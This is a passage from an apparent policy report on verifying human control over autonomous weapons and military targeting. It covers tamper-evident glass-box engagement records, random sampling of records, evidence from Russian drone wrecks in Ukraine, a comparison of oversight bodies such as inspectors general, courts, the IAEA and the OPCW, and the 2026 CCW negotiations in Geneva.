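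Seeded tests, like the false guns that airport software adds to X-ray images, measure what people catch. They take up reviewers' time, can damage trust between officers and supervisors, and create a danger that a false target will reach a weapon. A unit that sets its own tests can make them easy, and colleagues can warn each other about them. In the earlier invented example, nominal reviewers caught 10% of the tests and real reviewers caught 80%, so a catch multiplied the odds that a review was real by eight. If tip-offs raised the nominal reviewers' rate to 70%, a catch would multiply those odds by only about 1.1. Someone outside the unit should therefore choose the tests and their timing.

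Independent re-review of a random sample is harder to game, because officers can't know which decisions the reviewers will check. If two reviewers each spent half an hour per target on 100 approved and 20 refused targets, the work would take 120 person-hours. That is manageable for a headquarters but a burden for a small cell in combat.

As with the files on civilian harm, complaints cannot replace a random sample. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that patients on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different line of business, appealed about one in five denials of requests for procedures, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Successful appeals therefore covered about 16% of all denials. Nobody re-examined the denials that patients didn't appeal, so the share that would have failed an outside check could be anywhere from about 16% to 96%.

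A unit could still influence the result by keeping awkward cases out of the pool or choosing reviewers who share its assumptions. Inspectors should draw the sample from a list the unit can't edit, such as the record of weapons released. They should also let reviewers consult evidence outside the original file, because reviewers who had only the Minab file might well have approved the school as a target again.

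Operators also need protection when they refuse. Soldiers can already refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an officer whose file contains little evidence can usually only doubt that an attack is lawful. A rule could bar commanders from punishing refusals made in good faith, though some valid targets would then escape and some officers would refuse just to avoid responsibility. Commanders could evade the rule by giving people who refuse poor evaluations or reassigning them. Inspectors could compare the careers of officers who refuse often with those of their colleagues, but a single unit would have too few such officers to rule out chance.

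The most direct way to test whether officers can refuse a strike is to check what happened to each target they refused. If a unit's officers refused 50 targets and other officers approved 45 of them within a week without new evidence, the refusals had little effect. A later strike isn't always a bad sign, since the first officer may have asked for newer footage or an empty street and got it. Inspectors would have to match strikes by place and time, because a refused target can return under a new number. They would also need the strike logs of neighbouring units. A commander could game this check by offering officers targets that nobody intended to hit, or by adding a line of "new intelligence" before the second approval. Inspectors can check that line against the sensor and intelligence logs if nobody has altered them.

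## Could engagement records be made that an outsider can trust?

The armed force that carried out an attack normally keeps the logs, so an inspector has to ask whether anyone changed them before handing them over. For weapons that can attack by themselves, examining the software before use is rarely enough to avoid this problem.

### Why inspecting the weapon first isn't enough

Many drones could attack either on an operator's command or by themselves, depending only on their software. A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries have armed drones and won't give them up soon, as the physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

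To verify a rule that allows remote control but forbids autonomous attack, inspectors would have to examine the weapon's control software. Armed forces would regard that as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version an hour later. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for ways to verify compliance.

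Inspectors might need to see much less of the weapon. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that they examine only the part that fires the weapon and a "checkpoint", a short program that decides which commands reach that part. If the checkpoint accepts firing commands only from the operator's console, the rest of the software can stay secret. Most existing weapons don't have such separable parts, so armed forces would have to redesign them. An owner could also install the approved checkpoint before each visit and replace it afterwards. To detect this, Mittelsteadt proposes a device in the weapon that regularly computes a code from the checkpoint program and broadcasts the code to an observer, who would notice if it changed.

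### How a hash exposes a change

That code is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. In Mittelsteadt's example, the widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters beginning 675d7731. Changing even one comma in the text would produce a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the text.

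A toy version shows the principle. Suppose the record of an attack consists of four numbers: the operator's number (27), the target's number (518), the age in seconds of the picture on the operator's screen (240), and the time of the command to fire, 14:02:07, written as 140207. Start from zero. For each number in turn, multiply the running total by 31, add the number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973:

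| Number | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 × 31 + 27 = 27 | 27 |
| 518 | 27 × 31 + 518 = 1,355 | 1,355 |
| 240 | 1,355 × 31 + 240 = 42,245 | 2,353 |
| 140207 | 2,353 × 31 + 140,207 = 213,150 | 3,717 |

The code is 3717. If someone later changes 240 to 4, making it seem that the operator had a nearly live picture, the code becomes 6374. Anyone who kept the original code can tell that the record has changed.

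The toy is easy to cheat because it has only 9,973 possible codes. A forger could adjust some other detail until the code came out at 3717 again. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, which makes that search hopeless. Hash functions can become less secure over time, however. Researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that engineers combine the two, so that the result is secure if either one is.

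### Black boxes and glass boxes

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave up on proving what a weapon can do. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had commanded each attack. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with small changes. It works like this:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty body, whose inspectors check the recording devices.
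2. During an attack, the console saves a full record in a "black box" that stays with the state. The record holds what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. These two people might carry the codes in physical keys, without which the weapon won't work.
3. When the operator gives the command to fire, a "glass box" on the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. The name refers to its open design, which anyone can examine.
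4. Another glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Immediately afterwards, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon over the control link, and the weapon's glass box stores them too.
6. Inspectors collect the codes from both boxes during visits, or download them through a secure channel.
7. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the inspectors request the full records of attacks they have picked at random or found suspicious. They compute each hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

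The fifth step links a particular weapon to a particular console, since the weapon could have received the code only if the two were in contact. A command that came before the shot could have caused it.

Here is an invented attack on a truck, using the toy code:

| Time | Event | Stored in a glass box |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:20 | The operator selects the truck | – |
| 14:02:07.0 | The operator gives the command to fire | Console: 3717 and the time |
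| 14:02:07.6 | The drone launches a missile | Drone: hash of its own data and the time |
| 14:02:09 | The console's code reaches the drone | Drone: 3717 and 14:02:07.0 |
| Three weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | They copy the codes from both boxes |
| Five months later | Inspectors request the record | They recompute the hash |

If the air force hands over the original record, the inspectors compute a hash of 3717. If a staff officer has changed the age of the picture from 240 seconds to 4, they get 6374. The mismatch shows that this isn't the record the glass box sealed, although the inspectors can't tell from the hash which detail changed or why. Changing the number in the console's glass box as well wouldn't hide the edit, because the drone's box also holds 3717 and the inspectors copied both numbers months ago.

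The order of the times matters just as much. If the drone had fired at 14:02:06.5, half a second before the command, the inspectors would suspect that it had fired autonomously and that someone had added the command later to hide this. This check needs accurate clocks, because if the drone's clock ran one second fast, that shot would be recorded at 14:02:07.5 and appear to follow the command.

A thief who stole the collected codes could read the times stored with the hashes, which would show when each weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The times would usually be weeks old when inspectors collected them, though a remote download could expose more recent ones.

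Philippe and colleagues designed a more careful version of the same idea for nuclear talks. North Korea could hand over one short code that commits it to a complete list of its nuclear sites, then reveal the sites one at a time as negotiations advanced. Three of their techniques would improve an engagement record:

- **The owner adds a secret random number before hashing.** Without it, a thief could hash likely combinations of operator, target and time until one matched a short record.
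- **The inspectors supply a random number of their own.** A record containing the number they issued on Tuesday cannot date from Monday. The code they collect also proves that the record existed by the day of their visit, so a forger has only the time in between.
- **The owner hashes each part of the record separately**, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. To prove that one of eight parts is genuine, the owner reveals that part and three other codes. An air force could then show who gave the command and when without releasing video that might reveal how good its cameras are.

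*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies similar tools to individual warheads, under the name "Warhead Passport".

### How many records to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small share of the records if they choose them at random, after they have collected the codes. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − r × s)^n

where r is the share of attacks that broke the rule, s is the chance that the record of such an attack shows it, and n is the number of records checked. If 2% of attacks broke the rule and every record of one showed it, 100 records would reveal at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

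| Attacks that broke the rule | Share of their records that show it | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 100 | 87% |
| 2% | All | 150 | 95% |
| 2% | Half | 100 | 63% |
| 0.5% | All | 100 | 39% |
| 0.1% | All | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | All | 2,000 | 86% |

The total number of attacks barely affects the result. A sample of 100 gives 88% if there were 1,000 attacks and 87% if there were 100,000, so a smaller share of attacks needs checking as a war grows.

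If inspectors check a random sample of 100 records and find them all in order, they can be 95% confident only that violations make up less than about 3% of attacks. In a campaign of 20,000 attacks, there could still be nearly 600 violations.

Missing records can also invalidate the calculation. A state with violations in 2% of its attacks could hide them by losing, on average, only two of the 100 records that inspectors request. The rules would therefore have to count an unexplained missing record against the state, even though an enemy bomb may have destroyed the server. Encrypted copies at another site would make that excuse less common and less believable.

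### Attacks without codes and records without truth

Inspectors can randomly select only attacks for which they hold a code. If an armed force uses an unregistered weapon, or removes the glass box, the attack cannot be selected. Philippe and colleagues deal with undeclared nuclear sites by letting the other side name a location. The owner must then prove that it declared the site or accept a special inspection. Weapons inspectors could likewise name the time and place of a strike and ask for the matching record. This works only if somebody noticed the strike and has some idea who carried it out.

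Counting ammunition would also help. If a base received 200 missiles and has 120 left and codes for 71 launches, its staff have to explain the other nine. This would be much harder with cheap drones, since Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million, and inspectors couldn't check that many. Altmann calls the cost of the extra equipment negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft that carries missiles, but less so for a small drone that flies once.

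Staged records are a deeper problem, because a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since the glass box sealed it. All the codes would still match if an air force let software choose every target and had a soldier press a button at each prompt, or if one person used another's key. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their evidence trail would be hard to forge.

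*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a tamper-evident log to a logbook that the crew writes itself. People trust a flight recorder, by contrast, because someone other than the airline built and sealed it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes using a secure chip so that the chip's maker vouches for the software that writes an AI agent's records. A weapon's chip would often come from its owner's country or an ally, and an enemy might not accept that maker's word. A glass box partly solves this because its design is open for both sides to study, but somebody still has to check that each installed box matches the design.

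Staging a record is still much harder than editing one. The forger has to stage it during the attack, before knowing how the attack will end. The forger also has to do this for every prohibited attack, because nobody knows which ones the inspectors will pick. That takes many participants, any of whom might reveal the forgery.

### Destroyed weapons, lost links and broad approvals

Many armed drones explode when they hit the target, which destroys the glass box on board. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. But then all the evidence comes from the station, and the drone's box no longer provides an independent check on the console. A sealed chip in the drone could sign the data before the drone sends it, so that the station couldn't invent it later. Altmann says the rules for such weapons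 still need to be worked out.

Jamming creates a different gap in the record. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that keep homing on a target after losing contact with the operator, though they still rely on a person to tell targets apart. Suppose an operator locks such a drone onto a tank, jamming cuts the link five seconds later, and the drone strikes 25 seconds after that. If the console sends its code only after the attack, the code never arrives, and the drone's record looks like that of an autonomous attack. If the console instead sent the code with the lock command, the record would show that a person chose the tank and that nobody could call the drone off for the last 25 seconds. On a heavily jammed front, though, a state could blame jamming for any missing code.

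A single approval can also cover many targets. If a commander approves attacks on any armoured vehicle in a valley for two hours and drones destroy twelve, every shot comes after the command, so the timestamps are in the right order. Inspectors would still notice one command for twelve shots. That would violate the treaty Gubrud and Altmann propose, which requires a human to select each target. A state whose own rules allow such approvals would disagree, and no hash can settle the dispute. Sari (2026) argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked. On that view, a useful record needs evidence about each of the twelve vehicles as well as the commander's general order.

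### Evidence that needs no cooperation

All of this depends on the state installing the boxes and handing over the records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that outsiders could collect without the state's help. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya, and a senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used it that way. Kallenborn suggests judging such claims from how fast weapons react, how many operate together and what investigators find in the wreckage.

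A very short reaction time suggests that a person did not make the decision to fire. If a truck leaves a barn and a drone fires 0.3 seconds later, a person would barely have had time to press a button, let alone identify the truck. But an operator who had watched the barn all morning might react quickly, and an army could hide autonomy by programming its drones to wait ten seconds. Observers would also need sensors that captured both the truck's appearance and the shot.

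The number of drones can also be evidence. If 300 drones change course together when an air defence opens fire, it is unlikely that 300 people are steering them. But equally large groups can follow routes programmed in advance, which worries arms controllers much less, so adaptation to events is better evidence than size. Altmann would treat an implausibly fast reaction or too many separate groups of drones as a reason to request records.

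Recovered drones offer the most detailed evidence. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts found no antennas for contact with an operator and concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its minicomputer was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images that guided it and read code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

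The missing antennas rule out ordinary radio control, but some drones in this war receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so investigators also have to rule out a cable. The code is better evidence, since a drone controlled entirely by an operator would have less need to recognise targets. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and neither of the drones it showed the reporters was the fatal one, whose wreck doesn't appear in the article.

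Even a complete wreck would not show who chose the petrol station. Investigators believe that an operator programs each drone to fly to a specific place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks its final target there, such as the propane tanks. If so, a person may have decided to attack a civilian site, but the drone's computer contains no evidence of what that person knew about it.

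The V2U, an earlier Russian drone, shows how hard it is to generalise from wrecks. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. But CUAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built With Foreign Components* reports that a pilot can also fly the V2U using its camera. Both could be right about different versions. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia was using 30 to 50 of these drones a day by May 2025 and seems to have changed the design over time. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* covers a similar find in a Molniya, the type that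 later hit Zaporizhzhia, and notes that the find has not been independently confirmed.

The type of chip in a drone is weaker evidence about autonomy than it seems. Kallenborn says that an AI chip doesn't prove autonomy, but that the absence of one is strong evidence against it. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run AI on a small drone. Military drones may also destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and the Zaporizhzhia case gives armies a strong reason to encrypt the minicomputers they use in future. If autonomy is only a setting, a wreck may show that the drone could attack by itself without showing whether it did.

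### Is autonomy still unverifiable?

The US commission's claim is convincing for inspections in advance. For checks after an attack, it looks too strong in principle, because every part of the glass-box scheme uses familiar technology and armed forces already record their remote attacks. But no prototype appears to be public, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that developers still had to simulate the scheme, test hardware with the cooperation of states and study systematically how someone might cheat. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page overview by a panel of researchers, surveyed the challenges without proposing a system.

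Newer work comes mostly from neighbouring fields. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI agents, including autonomous weapons, to identified people and checking each action against its legal authority as it happens. They leave empirical testing as an open question.

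A more basic limit is that inspectors may get the records too late. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, said verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months for the records, perhaps a year. That is soon enough to hold a commander responsible, but it could be too late for a country that faces a surprise attack by autonomous weapons and wants to know whether its rival is cheating. Gubrud and Altmann accept that strategic weapons may need stronger measures.

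Governments would also have to want the evidence. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements have no oversight. In Geneva, a draft dropped a call for the effects of these weapons to be "traceable". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked states to restore the call, and states were still arguing over the word in September. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by lodging their codes with a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. A state falsely accused of an autonomous attack could then use that confirmation to clear itself.

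### A command is not a judgement

Both officers in the warehouse example would pass every test in this scheme, because each gave a command with their own key before the bomb fell and each record would match its hash. The scheme can establish whether a person gave the command, but its codes help in assessing that person's judgment only by protecting other evidence.

That protection can be valuable. In the invented attack on the truck, the sealed record shows that the operator fired while looking at a picture four minutes old. If the air force later learns that the truck had moved on and a bus had taken its place, it can't change the recorded 240 seconds without detection. But a hash is no use to someone who never gets the file. If the Pentagon had lodged a hash of the Minab targeting file on the day of the strike, it couldn't have released an edited version undetected, but it could still have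 kept the file secret.

Gubrud and Altmann set a standard for the decision itself. The commander must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could partly check this from the record by looking at whether the screen showed the original video or only the software's label for the target.

Inspectors could also replay the randomly chosen records to trained officers who don't know the outcome. Showing 100 records to 20 officers each, at ten minutes per replay, would take about 330 hours of officers' time. The officers would need clearance to watch the footage, so an armed force that agreed to hand over hashes might still refuse the replays.

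## Who could judge whether control was real?

Before anyone outside a unit can watch such replays, a government has to accept that person's right to judge them. Several kinds of body already judge some part of what armed forces do, and five tests help to compare them:

- Mandate: whether a law lets the body examine an attack, and whether somebody has to die or complain first.
- Access: whether it can make the armed force hand over displays, logs and messages.
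- Skill: whether its staff can interpret those records.
- Independence: whether the people it judges control its staff, budget or findings.
- Consequences: what happens if it finds that control was nominal.

### Reviewers, inspectors and judges at home

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to review new weapons. The lawyers and engineers who do these reviews see a weapon earlier and more closely than anyone else outside the project. But they usually work for the defence ministry that wants the weapon, and the protocol doesn't oblige them to publish anything. Researchers have found a standing review procedure in only a small minority of these states.

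A software update can also change how a weapon behaves after it has passed review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and attacks targets. It also encourages states to share their review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

An inspector general can look at how people use the weapon. The Pentagon's inspector general can open an audit without waiting for a complaint and demand almost any record, and these powers let the office document the dismantling of the civilian-protection programme. It could in principle examine the second warehouse officer even if the strike had harmed nobody. But the defence secretary can halt an inquiry on national security grounds, and the inspector general can only recommend changes or refer suspected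 crimes to prosecutors. The job is also insecure. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

Australia gave its military inspector general more power in an inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reservist, could compel soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors couldn't use the answers against them. After four years he reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. A separate office then had to build criminal cases without the compelled testimony, and the first murder charge came in 2023. Most of these killings happened at close range, so the inquiry offers little evidence about software, but it shows that an internal inspector with real powers can reach conclusions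 that are unwelcome to the force.

Germany's parliament and several of its courts examined an air strike that Colonel Georg Klein ordered near Kunduz in September 2009. Klein had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. The pilots had offered to fly low over the crowd first to scatter it, but Klein's command post declined. He relied on an informant who said by telephone that everyone there was an insurgent.

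The Bundestag's defence committee, which can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, spent almost two years on the case and split along party lines. Federal prosecutors dropped their investigation. When relatives sued, a court in Bonn watched the jets' infrared video and dismissed the claim. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately.

Nobody was punished, but the judges saw the combat footage, and nobody has since complained that this revealed secrets. The most useful evidence of Klein's control was arguably his refusal of the pilots' offer to fly low, because it shows, as the video alone can't, that he knew he had an alternative.

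In 2022 a Dutch court went further, ruling that the 2007 bombing of a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, was unlawful because the state hadn't produced enough evidence that the farmhouse was a military target. Nobody had fired from it for about 15 hours. As in the Uber case, the organisation with the records lost because it couldn't show a basis for its decision. American courts have mostly refused to hear such claims. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory, holding that judges may not second-guess the president's choice of target.

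### International investigators who have to ask

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission seems the natural candidate, but it can investigate only with states' consent. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for 15 independent experts who can inquire into alleged serious violations of the law of war. More than 70 states have accepted the commission's authority in advance, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The commission needs other states' consent for each inquiry. It offered its services after the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan accepted.

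The commission's only known investigation came in 2017, after an armoured vehicle belonging to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) hit a mine in eastern Ukraine and an American paramedic died. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry. Its team concluded that someone had recently laid an anti-vehicle mine, that the monitors were probably not the intended target, and that laying such a mine on a road civilians used broke the law. The inquiry's terms excluded the question of who had laid it, so the commission examined a crater and a wreck and never had to ask what a particular person knew. Under Article 90, it keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties to the conflict agree to publish them.

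The UN Human Rights Council can create a commission of inquiry by majority vote, without the accused state's consent, but the commission can't compel anyone to answer. The mission that accused the United States over Minab had to infer American officers' state of mind without a reply from Washington. Such commissions are good at gathering evidence from witnesses, satellite images and weapon fragments. Their main effects are publicity and files that prosecutors may use years later.

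The International Criminal Court can imprison people for crimes committed by its members' nationals or on its members' territory. This excludes American officers who bomb Iran, since neither country is a member. A member state must cooperate with the court but can withhold information that would damage its national security. The judges may then draw inferences about the missing facts, which can hurt the side relying on secrecy.

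The International Criminal Court's warrants of March 2024 against two Russian commanders concern months of strikes on Ukraine's power stations and grid. Prosecutors can more easily argue that a long series of similar strikes was deliberate than that one approval was reckless, because a judge has much less evidence about a single decision.

Judges have also tried to set a numerical standard. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target in the town of Knin. The trial judges treated 200 metres as the limit of honest error. In 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected that limit because no evidence supported it, and they acquitted him by three votes to two. A judge who set a minimum review time of, say, 60 seconds would face the same objection unless someone had first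 measured how reviewers behave when their control is real and when it is only nominal.

### Agencies that can weigh what they inspect

The two best-known inspectorates in arms control have something to weigh or sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and much of its work is bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

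Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150 and ships 130. It should have 420. If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure 411, nine kilograms are missing, and the agency treats eight as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement error could explain part of the gap, but the plant has to account for it. Inspectors use cameras and seals to cover the periods between visits, and the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council.

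The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can find evidence even after a chemical attack. Its inspectors send portions of each sample, together with control samples, to at least two laboratories. Those laboratories must keep passing tests that require them to identify unknown chemicals. In 2020 OPCW investigators linked sarin used on a Syrian town in 2017 to the government's stockpile, partly through impurities in the chemical. Member states later suspended Syria's voting rights.

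An officer who approves a target without reading about it leaves no residue and no material missing from a store. Inspectors could therefore use these agencies' methods to check the things around the decision, by counting missiles against launch codes or sealing recording devices, but not whether the officer paid attention.

Arms inspectors' procedures may be more useful than their instruments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state can't block it alone. No state is known to have used this right, though, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

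### Campaigners as monitors

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no inspection body. Members report each year on their stockpiles and on clearance. The mine treaty also allows fact-finding missions, but members have never sent one. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a research network that grew out of the campaigns for the bans, does most of the checking. Gubrud and Altmann call it the "de facto independent and respected verification mechanism".

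Publicity can produce results. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had broken the mine treaty two years earlier, after journalists and campaigners had reported the mines. But publicity works mainly on governments that care about the rule. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with a Harvard law clinic, points out that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person's presence sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by command. The same Claymore mine is legal with a hand-held trigger and illegal with a tripwire, and a researcher who finds one in a field can often see which it had. With a drone, one line in a settings file may determine whether a person or the software triggers an attack, so a monitor for autonomous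 weapons would depend much more on wrecks, leaks and intercepted signals.

The table below shows how well the existing bodies meet the five tests. The rows for the IAEA and OPCW describe their own fields, since neither has authority over targeting.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Skill | Independence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon reviewers | New weapons, before use | Nearly full | Law and engineering | Low | Can block or restrict a weapon |
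| Pentagon inspector general | Any operation, with no complaint needed | Wide, unless the defence secretary objects | Auditing; some targeting | Partial | Recommendations and referrals |
| Parliament | Whatever members choose | Varies by country | Depends on staff | High from the military, low from parties | Laws, budgets, resignations |
| National court | Someone must sue or prosecute | Can order evidence, but may defer to secrecy | Experts on request | High | Compensation or prison |
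| Fact-Finding Commission | Alleged serious violations, with consent | What the parties allow | High | High | Findings confidential by default |
| UN commission | Situations the council chooses | No power to compel | Strong on open sources | Fairly high | Publicity, files for prosecutors |
| International Criminal Court | Crimes within its jurisdiction | Members must cooperate, except over security secrets | High | High | Prison |
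| Mine and cluster monitor | None in the treaties | Open sources and visits | High | High, though governments help fund it | Publicity |
| IAEA and OPCW | Set by treaty | Routine visits | Very high | Fairly high | Report to the UN, loss of rights |

The bodies with the best access are the least independent. Among those with authority over strikes, only the inspector general and parliament can readily look into an attack that harmed nobody, and legislators rarely do. A state can combine these bodies, for example by letting an inspector general draw the random sample and a judge rule on disputed files.

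### What a treaty body would do

Gubrud and Altmann wanted a new organisation that would do more than collect codes from glass-box recording devices. Under their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), states would first declare which existing weapons they would destroy and which programmes they would end. The organisation would then help states consult each other about suspicions, inspect the devices, carry out inquiries and build expertise that few governments would have. A group of campaigners, modelled on Landmine Monitor, would independently look for anything the inspectors missed.

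Each state would make violations a crime and punish them under its own law. Soldiers and citizens would have a duty to refuse to take part and to report what they saw. Whistleblowers could be the best source on the quality of approvals, because they know which of their colleagues read the files.

In this 2013 version, the organisation could ask for an engagement record only when enough evidence supported a suspicion of autonomous attack. Altmann's later version adds records picked at random. This matters because suspicion usually starts with a visible disaster or a strange wreck, so an inspectorate that relied on it would have the same skewed sample as the investigators of civilian harm. Somebody would also have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the accused state would always say more was needed. A rule like the chemical convention's, under which the request succeeds unless a large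 majority blocks it, would settle that dispute.

Gubrud and Altmann don't think every agreement needs compliance measures. Armies regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have none. But neither weapon offers much military advantage, and violations leave distinctive wounds. Autonomous weapons may offer a large advantage, and an attack by one can look like any other attack.

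Human Rights Watch also suggests reporting duties, verification and regular meetings of the parties, and leaves the details to negotiators. More important, it proposes a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the "use of force" rather than over a type of weapon. This would cover software anywhere in the targeting process, including Lavender and Maven. The text under discussion in Geneva covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator, so even a perfect inspectorate under it would have had no authority over Minab, where people chose the building.

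The International Committee of the Red Cross has pressed for a treaty for years. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, and for a limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military target unless it is captured or damaged, whereas a bus carrying soldiers in the morning can be an ordinary bus by the time a weapon finds it. Both rules would be easier to check than a commander's state of mind, because an inspector could compare them with the weapon's list of target types. Neither rule would help an inspector judge an officer who approves strikes on buildings.

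### What the Geneva text says about incidents

The December 2025 draft has a section on accountability, and according to the chair, the report adopted in September 2026 still covers the subject. The draft says that responsibility can't pass to machines, and that states must hold individuals accountable through a responsible human chain of command. It leaves each state to investigate and report its own incidents, and doesn't name anyone outside the state to receive the reports.

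In a March statement, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft's measures on interfaces and training, and added that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Meaningful control also depends on accountability, because a state that never has to show its investigations to anyone has little reason to find out whether control was meaningful.

Even this modest duty seems to have shrunk. The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and said that one paragraph now gave only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The paragraph's position in the text suggests that it was the one on investigations. The report that the group adopted the next day also dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability,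 according to Human Rights Watch. Mexico's delegate had called three of those four properties the foundation for meaningful control and accountability, according to another United Nations transcript.

The loss of traceability affects inspection most. A state could comply with the remaining text using a weapon that keeps no usable record, then investigate an incident internally and conclude that it couldn't tell what had happened. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that most states supported.

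According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained before the adoption that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If that reading holds, a drone with an autonomous mode would fall under the text without anyone having to prove that the mode had been used. He also distinguished between a formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the system picks. By that test, a weapon sent against one particular column of vehicles is not autonomous under the text, while one sent to find any armoured vehicle in a valley is.

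Türkiye, which isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, said at the same meeting that it reads every "must" in the report as a reminder of duties a state already has. It therefore doesn't accept that the paragraph on legal reviews adds to its own duties.

### Two more years

The states of the CCW took up the report at their review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes the proposals. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

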